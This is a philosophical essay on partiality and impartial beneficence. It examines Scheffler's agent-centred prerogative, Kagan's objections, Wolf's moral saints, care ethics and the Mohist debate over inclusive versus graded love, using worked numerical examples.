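Philosophers such as Samuel Scheffler, Niko Kolodny and Simon Keller defend partiality without appealing to the general good. In *Families, Nations and Strangers*, Scheffler (1994) distinguishes between special duties that come from promises and contracts and "associative" duties, which Seglow (2010) describes as grounded in the relationship itself. On this view, Juan should go to Linda because she is his wife, and he would still have that reason even if marriage did nothing for the rest of humanity.

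Railton's own account of commitment lends this some support. He says that being committed to a person as an end means partly that she gives you reasons to act that do not depend on your other concerns. Railton is describing how Juan thinks, but a defender of relationships can add that Juan is right, and that Linda really does give him such reasons. Railton also notes that a loving husband might explain himself by saying "It's my wife" or "It's Anne". The first answer locates the reason in the marriage, and the second in Anne herself. But Anne is the same person to everyone who meets her, so anyone who gives the second answer still has to explain why her husband has more reason to help her than a passer-by has.

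Impartialists reply that defenders of such accounts must explain which relationships count and how much. Being someone's brother seems to matter, for example, while belonging to the same race does not. Defenders could say that only valuable relationships create duties. But if a relationship is valuable because it makes people's lives go better, the explanation again relies on impartial value. If it is valuable in some other way, defenders need to explain how, preferably without just listing the relationships most people already approve of.

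Closeness can increase what we owe people, but it can also permit us to impose burdens on them that we may not impose on others. Goodin points out that a state may conscript its own citizens but not foreigners living within its borders, and may dam a river when this disadvantages its own people but not when it disadvantages a country downstream. Similarly, a father may send his own son to bed early but not his neighbour's.

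Sidgwick noticed that people disagree widely about what husbands and wives, or parents and children, owe each other. When they argue about it, he says, each side predicts how a proposed rule would affect human happiness, which suggests that they are utilitarians without knowing it. That conclusion is premature. A daughter who thinks her brother should share the care of their mother is more likely to say that the present arrangement is unfair than that it lowers total happiness. Still, she too has to decide how much care is enough, and she can't work that out just from having a special duty.

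According to *Cosmopolitan Egalitarianism*, Scheffler looks for a middle way between extreme positions, one of which puts all the emphasis on general duties of equality. He does not claim that special duties always take priority. The woman would still want to know whether her brother's flat outweighs the sight of one child, or of thirty. An impartialist can tell her how to work it out, but she would need to know the effects of her choice, which nobody knows very well.

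### How strong the disposition should be

Indirect impartialists think the right strength of impartial beneficence is whatever strength does the most good. In *Consequentialism and our best selves*, Miles Tucker (2022) says that consequentialists should recommend only the desires, emotions and dispositions that will make the outcome best, choosing among those within a person's psychological control. The following figures, invented for illustration, show the good one woman might do over her lifetime with different degrees of concern for strangers.

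| Concern for strangers | Good done at home | Good done for strangers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100 | 50 | 150 |
| Moderate | 90 | 600 | 690 |
| Very strong, and she burns out | 30 | 400 | 430 |
| Very strong, and she does not burn out | 30 | 900 | 930 |

If very strong concern would burn her out, she does the most good with moderate concern. If she could sustain very strong concern, that would be best, even though her family would lose 60 units compared with the moderate case. When strangers stand to gain so much, the loss to her family rarely determines which level of concern is best, so an impartial case for loving one's family has to rest mainly on the claim that people who love their families do more for strangers in the long run.

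This defence of family life is therefore precarious, because if a drug prevented burnout, indirect impartialists would have to consider recommending the life in the bottom row. They also do not approve of partiality as it stands. Railton says that, by a consequentialist standard, people should do more for one another than they do now. But he expects much of this to come through better institutions, which would let people help without constantly disrupting their own lives.

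Someone who thinks that relationships are reasons in themselves cannot settle the question from the totals alone. They can agree that the woman in the top row cares too little about strangers and would be morally better in the second row. But they can also say that the woman in the bottom row has failed her family despite doing 930 units of good.

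## Self-regard and the permission to favour one's own life

Suppose the brother finds a new job, and the woman with 3,000 dollars decides to spend the money on a piano. She can no longer appeal to family ties, since she would be putting her own wishes ahead of thirty children's eyesight. Many people would still say that the choice is hers, and that paying for the operations would be more than is morally required. If they are right, becoming more beneficent might make her generous without correcting any fault.

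### Williams and the chemist

Bernard Williams famously argued against demanding such sacrifices in his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), a debate with the utilitarian J. J. C. Smart. In a passage reprinted as *Against Utilitarianism*, he describes George, a chemist who cannot find work. George's wife has to support the family, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare. George opposes chemical warfare, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone likely to pursue the research more zealously.

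A utilitarian would probably tell George to take the job, because his family would be better off and the research would go more slowly. Williams objects that this requires George to treat a conviction he has built his life around as one satisfaction among others, and to give it up because of what somebody else would do. Williams calls this an attack on George's integrity, because it separates what George does from what he believes in.

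Scheffler (1982), in *The Rejection of Consequentialism*, finds the objection unclear. Almost every moral theory would require people to abandon their projects if things got bad enough, so this requirement cannot be a special fault of utilitarianism. He thinks the real trouble is that utilitarianism lets people devote time and energy to their work, friends and ambitions only in strict proportion to the value of each from an impersonal standpoint. But people come to care about these things without first working out how much they matter to the world.

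Marshall (2025) reads Williams differently, as objecting that impartial theories alienate people from their ethical judgments about their projects rather than from their desires. This reading fits George, who needs the salary but refuses the job because he thinks the work is wrong. It offers less support for the woman's piano playing, unless she believes it is ethically important that she play.

On either reading, Williams objects to a demand. Scheffler says that a person whose own project is to bring about the best outcomes is not alienated from anything when he does so. The integrity objection therefore gives no reason to think worse of a woman who gives her money away because she most wants to help strangers.

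### Scheffler's prerogative

Scheffler proposes an agent-centred prerogative, a permission to give one's own interests more weight than they have from an impartial standpoint. He first rejects a simple version, on which people must do the most good half the time and may do anything at all in the other half. It would divide each person into a perfect consequentialist and a perfect egoist, and the egoist would be free from all moral restraint. Scheffler ties the permission to the cost of helping instead. As he restated it in 1992, a person may decline the best act if

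L ≤ M × C

where L is the net loss to others if she declines, C is the net cost to her of not declining, and M is the number of times more weight she may give her own interests than anyone else's.

Suppose the woman would lose 20 units of well-being by going without the piano. If M is 10, she may buy it as long as others lose no more than 200 units. If M is 3, the limit is 60. Now suppose each eye operation gives a child 100 units. With M at 10, she may buy the piano only if her money would otherwise cure no more than two children. But her money would cure thirty, who would lose 3,000 units in total if she bought the piano, so M would have to be at least 150 for her to be permitted to buy it.

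Scheffler does not fix M, and he calls the mathematical precision "wholly artificial". Still, the figures show that a permission that sounds generous can leave a great deal of duty in place when a small sacrifice does a lot of good. Suppose the woman keeps giving 3,000 dollars at a time, and each gift does the same good but hurts her more than the last. With M at 10, she may stop once the next gift would harm her by 300 units. If M were 1, she could not stop until the next gift would harm her by 3,000 units, as much as it would benefit the children, which is also the point at which Singer's stronger principle would let her stop.

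A fixed multiple also gives odd results when the sacrifice is very large. If M is 10 and all lives count the same, she may refuse to die for ten strangers but not for eleven. Scheffler leaves open whether some sacrifices are so great that morality can never require them. *A Non-proportional Hybrid Moral Theory* (1997) revises the prerogative by dropping the fixed proportion between losses and reasons.

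Bennett (1989) observes in *Two Departures from Consequentialism* that Scheffler's permission covers everything a person naturally wants, including someone else's well-being. It would therefore have allowed the woman to pay her brother's rent, if the stakes for others were low enough. But it would equally have allowed her to keep the money for herself, because it lets her favour him without obliging her to. Scheffler suggests an exception for obligations that people take on voluntarily, but this would not cover her obligations as a sister, since she did not choose to be one.

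### Using less of a permission

Suppose now that the woman's 3,000 dollars could do only 150 units of good for others. If M is 10, she may buy the piano, so if she gives the money away she uses less of her permission than she could and goes beyond her duty. Someone who thinks M is 3 would put the limit at 60 and say that she had no such permission and that the same gift was her duty.

People can become more beneficent by caring more about others or by changing their moral beliefs. Suppose one woman comes to care more about strangers and gives them money she still believes she could rightly have kept. She need not have been wrong about anything, before or after. Another woman gives more because she comes to believe that she may keep less. If she is mistaken, she has acquired a false belief about morality, however much good her money does.

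The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale would detect a change in someone's moral opinions more readily than a change in how much they care about others. A woman who gave away half her income but was certain that nobody has to could get a low score.

### The rich uncle

Kagan (1984), in *Does Consequentialism Demand Too Much?*, argues that Scheffler's formula would permit murder, because it depends on how much other people lose but not on whether the loss comes from harming them or from failing to help them.

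Kagan says most of us think that nobody is required to pay 10,000 dollars to save a stranger's life. Suppose the payment would cost the woman 50 units, and death would cost the stranger 2,000. M must be at least 40 for her to be allowed to keep the money. But then she may also kill her rich uncle to inherit 10,000 dollars, because he would lose 2,000 units and she would forgo 50 by sparing him. Setting M at 10 would forbid killing the uncle, but it would also require her to pay to save the stranger.

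In his 1992 essay, Scheffler replies that she loses much less than 50 units by sparing the uncle. A murderer who gets the money also suffers horror and shame, risks prison and perhaps damages his personality, so he is arguably worse off than if he had gone without it. People also tend to suffer more from giving up what they have than from not getting something new. So a permission large enough to let her keep her savings might still be too small to let her kill the uncle.

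Horror and shame would reduce what an ordinary person gained by killing his uncle for 10,000 dollars. A man who felt neither might gain the full amount's worth, and the formula seems to reward him for being a psychopath. Scheffler doubts that the murder would be good for him. He also says that if people routinely killed for profit, the results would be catastrophic, but he concedes that no single murder has those results, and the formula applies to one act at a time.

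Scheffler therefore considers letting people favour themselves only if they do not harm others in the process. He would still allow harm that produced the best outcome overall. Critics might reply that any good reason for this limit would also support a ban on killing one person to prevent five murders, which Scheffler finds very hard to justify. He answers that a rule against harming people is easier to teach, absorb and obey than a duty to prevent harm. That is a sensible reason for deciding which self-interested conduct to permit, and it does not imply that harm is wrong when it does the most good.

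Scheffler thinks the answer has considerable force but does not claim it settles the matter. People who accept ordinary prohibitions on harming others can avoid the problem more easily by combining those prohibitions with the prerogative. Kagan's example shows that the permission to favour oneself needs a limit, but not that the woman has to sell her piano.

### Headaches and pianos

Kagan also asks why anyone should have this permission, and he looks for an answer in Thomas Nagel's lectures *The Limits of Objectivity* (1980). Nagel contrasts the personal standpoint, from which someone sees the world through her own ambitions and attachments, with the objective standpoint, from which she looks at those ambitions and attachments from outside. If she has a bad headache, he says, anyone has a reason to want it to stop. If she badly wants to become a first-rate pianist, she has a reason to practise,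 but other people have very little reason to care whether she does. From outside, they can understand why her ambition gives her reasons without sharing them.

Nagel thinks such agent-relative reasons limit what we must do for the general good. How much they limit it depends on how strong they are. Blindness is much more like a headache than an unfulfilled ambition, so the children's need gives everyone a reason to help, and thirty such needs might outweigh any reason to buy a piano.

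Kagan doubts that Nagel has explained the difference. A piano may have value only because somebody wants to play it, but her desire to play might still give everyone some reason to help her.

He also sees a difficulty in explaining generosity. If the woman may keep her money because her own reasons outweigh the children's, then she acts against the weightier reasons when she gives it away, which is a strange way to describe a gift most people would admire. Scheffler's formula avoids the problem because it allows her to multiply her own interests by M but doesn't require her to.

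Scheffler has to explain why a person may give her own interests extra weight. He argues that people naturally care about their own projects out of proportion to the projects' impersonal value, and that one reasonable way for morality to take account of this is to free them from always having to do what is best. Kagan replies that people's inclination to act in a certain way cannot by itself make it permissible to do so. If it could, much more selfishness would be permissible than Scheffler wants.

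Kagan suggests two ways to improve the argument. The first is to argue that people may lack the motivation that a genuine requirement to do the most good would need. The second is to argue that commitments and close relationships are valuable and cannot exist unless people have some freedom from that requirement. He is not sure that either works, and the second risks turning into Railton's defence of Juan's marriage, in which the permission lasts only as long as it makes the world go better. Kagan ends by warning that if nobody can defend the intuition that consequentialism demands too much, the intuition may be wrong, in which case the woman who gives away her piano money has done no more than she should.

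### Moral saints

Giving the money may reflect well on her even if she did not have to. David Heyd, whose book *Supererogation* (1982) Kagan also reviews, thinks that acts beyond duty have a special value because they are optional. On one interpretation, he means that such a donor gives because she wants to help and not because she must. Kagan answers that people can help out of concern even when they have a duty to help. He is surely right, since parents have a duty to feed their children and most also want to. What the gift shows about her character depends on why she made it, whatever the value of M.

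In *Moral Saints*, Wolf (1982) describes two kinds of people whose every action is as morally good as possible. The Loving Saint finds his happiness in the happiness of others, so he devotes himself to them gladly. The Rational Saint wants the things most people want but gives them up out of duty and feels the loss.

Wolf is glad that neither she nor the people she cares about most are moral saints, whether Loving or Rational. A man who spends all his time feeding the hungry has none left for reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or improving his backhand. Because he must avoid giving offence, he may also be humourless or bland. The Loving Saint gives up his fishing trip or his hot fudge sundae so cheerfully that Wolf wonders how much he loves them. The Rational Saint does love such things, so she suspects that he gives them up out of self-hatred or a pathological fear of damnation.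 Both seem to her to lack a personal self or to deny having one.

She rejects the assumption that it is always better to be morally better, but she does not conclude that saints are morally worse than the rest of us. She thinks Katharine Hepburn or Jane Austen is as good a role model as Mother Teresa, but that it would be "absurd to deny" that Mother Teresa is a morally better person. She also does not accept that altruism stops deserving moral praise at some fixed point, at least until the altruist becomes worse off than everyone he helps.

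Wolf thinks we can also judge a life from "the point of view of individual perfection", by asking what kind of person it would be good to be. This differs from asking what is in someone's interest. The Loving Saint has everything he wants, yet Wolf says some parents would have reason to be sorry if their child became one. It also differs from indirect consequentialism, because Wolf values pursuits such as playing the oboe for their own sake. She grants that the happiness a more rounded life would add is tiny beside the good a saint could do for the sick and starving.

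Her argument is about an extreme, however, and few people who become more beneficent come close to it. If the woman raises her giving from 1 per cent of her income to 10 per cent, she may still have plenty of time for the piano. Wolf could welcome that change from both points of view, since she thinks moral goodness has some, but limited, value in a good life. She does not say how far a person can go before the losses outweigh the gains.

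Adams (1984), in *Saints*, replies that real saints are nothing like Wolf's. St Francis was eccentric, and Gandhi offended people by being very truthful when he could have been very nice. Adams thinks saints are more likely to have an exceptional capacity for joy than to be melancholy. Carbonell (2009), in *What Moral Saints Look Like*, draws on the life of a real moral saint and likewise finds that being one is not so bad.

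Wolf could answer that these people were not as morally good as possible, and that their charm came from the ways they fell short. That would save her definition, but her argument would then apply to no one who has ever lived. People may remember the colourful saints and forget the dull ones, so Adams's examples may not be typical, but they do show that great devotion to others can go together with a strong personality. Research on committed altruists would be needed to establish how often it does, and how often such people burn out.

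### Duties to oneself

Wolf considers playing the piano good but not morally good. Many philosophers have viewed self-regard the same way. In *Altruism Versus Self-Interest*, Badhwar finds that moral philosophers of the last two centuries have typically equated moral concern with some form of altruism and regarded concern for one's own interests as nonmoral, even when they recognised duties to oneself.

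Kant recognised duties to oneself. As Wolf explains, he held that we must increase our natural as well as our moral perfection, which includes developing our talents. A gifted pianist who gave up practising to earn more for charity might therefore be neglecting something she owes herself. Although she can decline to use a permission, she cannot set aside a duty just because she wants to be generous. Kant's duty still protects less of her life than Scheffler's prerogative does, because it covers developing a talent but not taking a holiday. Wolf also thinks reverence for the moral law would be an odd reason for wanting to dance as well as Fred Astaire.

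Stark (1997), in *The Rationality of Valuing Oneself*, reports Thomas Hill's view that people who fail to value their moral rights properly violate a duty to themselves. One of his examples is the Deferential Wife. If she believes that her wishes count for less than her husband's, she does not think she is permitted to favour her own life. She therefore differs from a generous woman who knows she has that permission and chooses to use less of it.

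Jean Hampton (1993) applies the same thought to selflessness in *Selflessness and the Loss of Self*. She begins with Kierkegaard's remark that a person can lose himself as quietly as if it were nothing, although he would be sure to notice the loss of an arm, a leg or five dollars. For Hampton, selflessness can be a failure of self-respect. If she is right, a mother who serves her family until she has no wishes of her own has a moral failing rather than too much virtue, because she does not recognise that she matters as much as the people she serves.

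This objection counts against self-effacement more than against impartiality. As the earlier table showed, a woman who merely gives herself less weight passes nearly everything on to her family, so her life is much closer to that of Hampton's selfless mother than to Sidgwick's ideal. A fully impartial woman gives herself the same weight as everyone else, and she goes without the piano because there are thirty children and only one of her.

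Her reasons would show no lack of self-respect. Hampton might still worry about the result if she kept giving until little remained of her own life, as Zohny's Beneficent did. Giving her own interests the same weight as everyone else's would not protect her much, because the needy greatly outnumber her.

A person can become less selfish without caring less about herself. Adams (1997) argues that selfishness is not essentially an excess of self-love, and that healthy self-love is normally in harmony with a commitment to the common good. If so, the best way to make a selfish person more beneficent may be to increase the weight she gives strangers' interests without reducing the weight she gives her own.

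### Better conduct and better character

Suppose two women each give 3,000 dollars for children's eye operations and go without a piano. The first loves music but thinks the children's sight matters more, while the second thinks that what she wants never matters. Their gifts do equal good. If M, the extra weight Scheffler lets people give their own interests, is large enough that the women could have kept the money, he would say that both did more than they had to, whereas Kagan suspects that neither was free to keep it.

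Wolf could call the first woman morally better for her gift and still hope that she does not give up music altogether. Hampton would find a fault in the second woman's character, even though her conduct had improved. If the second woman was also wasting a talent, a Kantian might say that even her conduct had not clearly improved, because she had helped the children by neglecting a duty to herself.

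## The care ethics case against impartial concern as the moral ideal

Wolf did not want to be a moral saint, but she accepted that saints are morally better than other people. Care ethicists question the standard by which saints are judged better. They think morality begins with responding well to the particular people who depend on us, and they deny that someone matures morally by replacing that kind of concern with a more impartial one.

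### Gilligan and Kohlberg's stages

The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg held that moral judgment develops through six stages in a fixed order. *In a Different Voice* (Gilligan, 1985) explains that these stages form three levels. People first think about their own needs, then accept the expectations of those around them, and, if they reach the highest level, judge everyone's claims impartially by universal principles of justice. At the third stage, people think being good means pleasing or helping others and winning their approval. Kohlberg found that women typically stopped there, though he expected them to move on once they faced problems their relationships could not solve.

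Gilligan objects that Kohlberg derived his stages from a study of males alone. She also finds it paradoxical that women score as morally immature on his scale because of the sensitivity to others' needs for which people have traditionally praised them.

Gilligan interviewed women who were deciding whether to have an abortion, and let them say for themselves what the moral problem was. The sequence she found also runs from an egocentric to a universal perspective, but it concerns conflicts between self and others and how to care for both. So she thinks the most mature person cares about people beyond her own circle, but she disputes that maturity consists in detaching moral judgment from feeling and from the details of people's lives.

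Gilligan's criticism bears only indirectly on impartial beneficence, because Kohlberg was ranking ways of reasoning about justice. Someone could reason at his sixth stage and never give anything to anyone. Kohlberg's all-male sample was a poor basis for a theory of human development, but a better sample would not show which kind of judgment is morally superior. Both Kohlberg's decision to rank impartial principles highest and Gilligan's challenge to that ranking need a moral argument.

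Later research found that the sexes differ less than readers of Gilligan might expect. Jaffee and Hyde pooled earlier studies in *Gender Differences in Moral Orientation* and found that women scored 0.28 standard deviations higher than men on reasoning about care, while men scored 0.19 higher on reasoning about justice. If scores follow a bell curve, the gap in care reasoning puts the average woman above about 61 per cent of men, compared with 50 per cent if there were no gap. *Gender Differences in Moral Sensitivity* (2011), which combined 19 studies of how readily people notice moral issues, reports a similar gap of 0.25 in favour of women. But even if men and women reasoned identically, Kohlberg might still have been wrong to treat impartial principle as the highest form of moral reasoning.

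### Caring for and caring about

Noddings (1984) argues in *Caring* that the basic unit of ethics is a relation between two people, a carer and the person cared for. The carer becomes engrossed in the other person, tries to feel what he feels, and is moved to act for him almost as she would for herself. The person cared for completes the relation by responding, which even a baby can do by smiling or wriggling.

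Nobody can have such a relation with all of humanity. We can "care about" everyone, in the sense of being ready to care for anyone we meet, but Noddings thinks this is much easier than caring for someone and worth much less. She imagines sending five dollars to starving children in Cambodia, feeling somewhat satisfied, and never learning whether the money bought food, guns or a politician's new Cadillac. She warns that people who try to care for everyone end up replacing care with talk and abstract problem-solving.

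Noddings concludes from this that obligation has a limit. She holds that we must care for people with whom we have, or could now have, a relation, and that the obligation is stronger the more their response can grow. A stranger who comes to the door asking for help has a claim on us, even if we dread his visit. But Noddings writes, "I am not obliged to care for starving children in Africa", because their response could not reach her unless she abandoned the people she is already obliged to care for. She may still choose to do something for them.

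Noddings would therefore let the woman with 3,000 dollars pay her brother's rent, and for a more radical reason than Scheffler's. She thinks it makes no difference whether thirty children or thirty thousand stand to go blind, while Scheffler's prerogative no longer allows this choice if the number is large enough.

However, her argument depends partly on the brother. Once he has a job and the woman is thinking of buying a piano, she would abandon nobody by paying for the operations. The only reason left for not paying is that she will never see the children respond. That may show that she has no caring relation with them, but it is hard to see why it should cancel a duty to help. A girl who regains her sight will smile at the surgeon and at her mother whether or not the donor is there. We cannot care for everyone, but that does not excuse us from helping some people far away, which is all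 that Singer's standing order requires. Cassidy's *Starving Children in Africa* examines this choice between Noddings and Singer.

### Dependency

Virginia Held gives care ethics a broader foundation. In *The Ethics of Care* (Held, 2006), she points out that every adult capable of impartial reasoning is alive because someone looked after them as a child. Moral philosophers have often started with independent adults working out rules for living together, as if people had sprung up like mushrooms, an image Held takes from Hobbes.

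Held draws on Eva Kittay, who argues that this picture hides how much people depend on others when they are young, ill, old or disabled, and hides the people who do the unpaid "dependency work" of looking after them. Held concludes that care is the most basic moral value, because families have survived for centuries with very little justice, but without care nobody would survive to be treated justly.

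People would not survive without food either, and few philosophers think that farming is more basic to morality than justice. Held's better argument is that children do not develop properly if adults meet their needs mechanically. They have to experience trust and affection from particular people. This is a good reason not to want a world in which parents feel no more for their own children than for anyone else's. But an impartialist can accept it, as Goodin did when he said that children may need a champion of their own. The thirty children are dependants too, and however devoted their mothers are, they still need someone to pay for their surgery.

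Held also challenges the idea that care for one's family is a kind of altruism. A mother's interests are tied to her son's, and when she nurses him she is acting for both of them together. If so, the earlier table of weights misdescribes her by giving "self" and "family" separate shares, as though everything she spent on him were a loss to her. Still, strangers get a separate share on any view, and she cannot spend the same money on them and on her son.

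### Getting better at caring

For care ethicists, moral improvement means becoming more attentive to what someone needs, more responsive to it, and better at helping. Noddings describes a teacher who loves mathematics and has a pupil who hates it. The teacher decides that he must learn to love it too, which sounds kind, but she has never asked how it feels to hate mathematics. She would do better to begin with the subject as he sees it, "bleak, jumbled, scary, boring", and help him find his own reason to learn it or let him honestly reject it.

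Held says that a caring person needs both the right motives and skill in the work of care. She adds that feelings need educating, since too much empathy can lead people to wrongly deny themselves, and concern for someone can turn into controlling them.

This sort of improvement also depends on other people. Noddings (1999) observes in *Two Concepts of Caring* that teachers may care deeply while their pupils complain that nobody cares. The teachers deserve credit for trying, but something has gone wrong in their relationship with the pupils, and a stronger motive or a better principle won't necessarily fix it.

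The woman who pays her brother's rent might improve morally by finding out whether he would rather have help looking for work. This improvement would not show up in her donations or her score on the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. An impartialist should still welcome it, because aid workers who do not listen can easily deliver food to people who need something else more urgently.

Held tries to construct a case in which the two ideals conflict. A teacher who is also a father has a special gift for helping troubled children. He calculates that he would do the most good by staying late at school and leaving his own child to his wife and others, even after counting what his child would gain from his company. From the perspective of care, he thinks he should go home. Held thinks the claim of care is at least as valid as the impartial one, and that the father need not think every father should do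 the same.

Held has described a man torn between two sets of people he cares for, not between people he cares for and distant strangers. He knows his pupils and they respond to him, so by Noddings's criteria he has obligations to them as well. Many readers will still want him to go home, but care ethicists have no agreed way of telling him how many troubled pupils would justify his staying at school.

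### Parochialism and the burden on women

A morality of close relationships can leave people very unequal even when everyone lives up to it. Two fathers may be equally attentive and devoted, yet one can buy his daughter a violin while the other cannot buy his daughter glasses. Marilyn Friedman, whom Held quotes, argues that if everybody favours their own and nobody redistributes wealth, only some people will be able to flourish through their close relationships. Noddings herself later said that people who care only for their own can make those they care for selfish and insensitive.

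Critics also worry about who does the caring. The political theorist Joan Tronto complains that societies undervalue and underpay this work and leave a disproportionate share of it to people with little power. Diemut Bubeck argues that anyone who praises care without asking who bears its burdens helps to exploit women. (Held reports both arguments and largely agrees with them.)

For some of the women Gilligan interviewed, the burden had become part of their morality. One, a 31-year-old graduate, believed it would be right to steal a drug to save someone else's life but found it very hard to defend stealing one to save her own. Like Hampton's selfless mother, she gives herself less weight than other people. Gilligan does not regard this as moral maturity, and a more impartial woman would not make the same mistake.

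Care ethicists can answer that good care includes care for the carer and a fair division of the work. But a daughter who asks why she nurses her mother while her brother does nothing is comparing her own claims with her brother's without favouring either. Bubeck thinks such considerations of fairness arise within the practice of care, whereas Held treats justice as a distinct value. On either view, people need some impartiality even within the family.

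### How far care can reach

In 1999 Noddings admitted that she had paid too little attention to "caring about". She now thought it might be the foundation of justice, and often the only kind of care we can offer. But she still ranked it below "caring for", because she valued it as a means of creating conditions in which people far away can care for each other. On her view, donors should therefore follow up to see whether their money has that effect. Mrs Jellyby fails this test too, since the distant people she means to help resent her.

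Noddings later replied to Singer directly in *Care Ethics, Caregiving, and Global Caring*. By then he was asking people in rich countries to give at least 1 per cent of their income, far less than he had asked in 1971, and calling it seriously wrong to give less. Noddings refuses to condemn a family that falls short, because a parent may need nursing or the roof may need repair. She even defends paying hundreds of dollars for the family dog's operation when the money might save a child in Africa, arguing that the owners took responsibility for the dog when they brought her home. She would prefer governments to take on the duty, and says many people would gladly pay an extra 1 per cent in tax.

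Taxes are steadier than donations, and they spare people from choosing among Darfur, Haiti and their own inner cities. But a family with a leaking roof has to pay taxes too, and if it can afford 1 per cent in tax, it could probably have afforded to give 1 per cent to Oxfam. The tax would also still need support from voters who care about distant people, as Persson and Savulescu pointed out.

Michael Slote wants to base all of morality on care. In *Caring versus the Philosophers* (Slote, 1999) he says that a good person combines intense concern for people she knows with humanitarian concern for people in general, and that neither should dwarf the other. She balances the two groups as wholes, so she need not care as much about any one stranger as about her brother. But Slote would probably say that the woman in the first example, who gave strangers less than 3 per cent of her money, cared too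 little about them.

He does not want her to keep checking the balance, just as a mother who loves her two children equally does not have to remind herself to do so. That works for people whose concern is already balanced, but someone whose concern is lopsided may not feel that anything is wrong and might need the principle to discover her fault.

In later work Slote explains the difference in our duties by differences in empathy. People with fully developed empathy feel more for a child drowning in front of them than for one they only hear about, so ignoring the first child is worse, though ignoring the second is also wrong. On this view, strangers have a claim on our help, though not always an equal one. But empathy can also fade as the number of victims grows, and nobody concludes that we owe less to thirty children than to one. Slote therefore needs a criterion other than empathy to decide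 which variations in empathy matter morally.

Held instead argues that justice should have priority in the law and care among family and friends, with a thinner form of care connecting all human beings and making them willing to respect one another's rights. She insists that care must extend to the needs of distant people. But the thirty children are outside both the woman's family and her legal system, and Held does not say how much of the 3,000 dollars they should get. She acknowledges that philosophers are still working out how care and justice fit together.

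Of these writers, only the early Noddings denies that we are obliged to help distant strangers, and even she does not object to a donor who neglects nobody at home. Suppose the woman raised the weight she gives strangers from 0.05 to 0.2 while remaining as attentive to her brother as before. Slote would count this as moral improvement, and Held could too, if the woman made the effort to learn what the strangers needed. The Noddings of 1984 would suspect that little had changed except how the woman described herself. All three would think the woman had become worse if she had stopped listening to her brother in order to attend to strangers.

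## Graded love in Confucian and Christian ethics, and the Mohist challenge

Chinese philosophers were debating whether to love everyone equally more than two thousand years before Noddings replied to Singer. Confucius (551–479 BCE) and his followers taught graded love, the view that care should be strongest for parents and other kin and weaken as it extends outward. Mozi, who probably taught in the later fifth century BCE, proposed inclusive care (*jian ai*), the view that people should care for others' families and states as for their own. Rival states were constantly at war, and some Mohists, as Mozi's followers are known, became experts in siege defence and hurried to help cities under attack, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mohism*.

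### Mozi's arguments

The fullest statement of the doctrine is *Universal Love III* (*兼愛下*), available on the Chinese Text Project in W. P. Mei's English translation. Mozi begins with the worst troubles of his time. Large states attack small ones, the strong oppress the weak, fathers lack affection and sons neglect their parents. He says these troubles come from people who hate and injure others, and that such people are partial. If everyone regarded other people's states and families as they regard their own, he argues, nobody would attack them.

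A mother can love her son best without wishing her neighbour's son any harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that *bie*, the word Mei translates as "partiality", means excluding other people from moral concern in these essays. Mozi is therefore comparing inclusive care with complete disregard for others, and he never considers caring about everyone in different degrees. He gives a strong argument against giving strangers no weight, but he does not show that they should have the same weight as one's family.

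He next asks his opponents to imagine a man putting on armour for a battle he may not survive. The man must leave his parents, wife and children with one of two friends. The first believes in partiality, and lets his friends go hungry and leaves them unburied when they die. The second believes in inclusive care, and feeds his friends, nurses them and looks after their parents as his own. Mozi says nobody is foolish enough to choose the first friend, so even people who argue against inclusive care choose it in practice.

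The partial friend in this story is a bad friend by anyone's standards. Mencius, the most influential Confucian after Confucius, asked a king about a man who left his wife and children with a friend and came home to find them cold and hungry. In Eno's (2016) translation of the *Mencius*, the king answers that the man should discard such a friend. Confucians expect people to keep such a trust because friendship creates its own duties.

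The soldier might even do better with a friend who practises graded love. Suppose the friend has 20 loaves to divide among his own two children, the soldier's two, and sixteen hungry children in the street. If he is strictly impartial and all are equally hungry, each child gets one loaf, so the soldier's children get two between them. If he weights each of his own children at 1, each of the soldier's at 0.8 and each of the others at 0.05, and divides the bread in proportion, the soldier's children get about seven between them.

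The soldier's choice also shows only what he wants from other people. He could want an impartial guardian for his children and still favour them himself. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Mohists assumed he was choosing a way of life for the whole of society, so he could not make an exception for himself. This assumption strengthens the argument. But a father choosing rules for everyone might well require friends to look after those entrusted to them and somebody to feed orphans, while leaving parents free to love their own children most.

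Mozi tells a similar story about rulers. In a year of plague and famine, people would rather live under a ruler who feeds and nurses them than under one who looks after himself because life is short. This argument is stronger, since a ruler is responsible for all his subjects and should not feed only his relatives. But it supports impartiality only within a state, since the same people would probably want their ruler to feed them before sending grain abroad.

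### Can people learn inclusive care?

Mozi's critics said that practising inclusive care was like picking up Mount Tai and leaping over rivers with it. He replied that nobody had ever leapt over a river carrying a mountain, whereas the ancient sage-kings had practised inclusive care. Kings Wen and Wu, for example, rewarded the virtuous and punished the wicked without favouring their own relatives.

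Mozi added that rulers had led people to do much harder things. When Lord Ling of Jing admired slender waists, his subjects ate no more than once a day, until they could not stand without support. The lord of Yue admired courage, and his soldiers advanced into a burning boat when he beat the drum. Mozi thought that if rulers rewarded inclusive care and threatened to punish its opposite, people would take to it as naturally as water flows downhill.

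These examples show how quickly conduct can change. But a courtier who starved himself wanted his lord's approval, which he could get without changing whom he loved. A king could use the same methods to make people feed orphans, but probably not to make them care about the orphans as much as about their own children. Likewise, King Wen's fairness shows how he governed, but we can learn little from it about how he felt about his sons. Mozi therefore has a practical programme for moral improvement if that means better conduct, but he has much less to offer if it means better motives.

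Mozi also had to answer the charge that inclusive care harms one's parents. He says a filial son wants other people to love his parents, so he should love theirs first, and they will repay him as people repay the gift of a peach with a plum. This is sensible advice in a village, but it gives nobody a reason to help people who can't reciprocate. The thirty children whose sight the woman could save will never be able to help her brother. Mozi also takes the son's partiality for granted and recommends kindness to others as a means of serving it.

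### Equal concern or concern for everyone

Scholars disagree about how much impartiality Mozi demanded. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mozi (Mo-tzu, c. 400s—300s B.C.E.)* describes a concern that does not distinguish between self and other, or between associates and strangers. The philosopher Hui-chieh Loy thinks Mozi's inclusive care never required absolute impartiality, and *Loy on inclusive care and partial virtue*, a discussion of his work, agrees that it did not mean treating all people the same or feeling the same about them.

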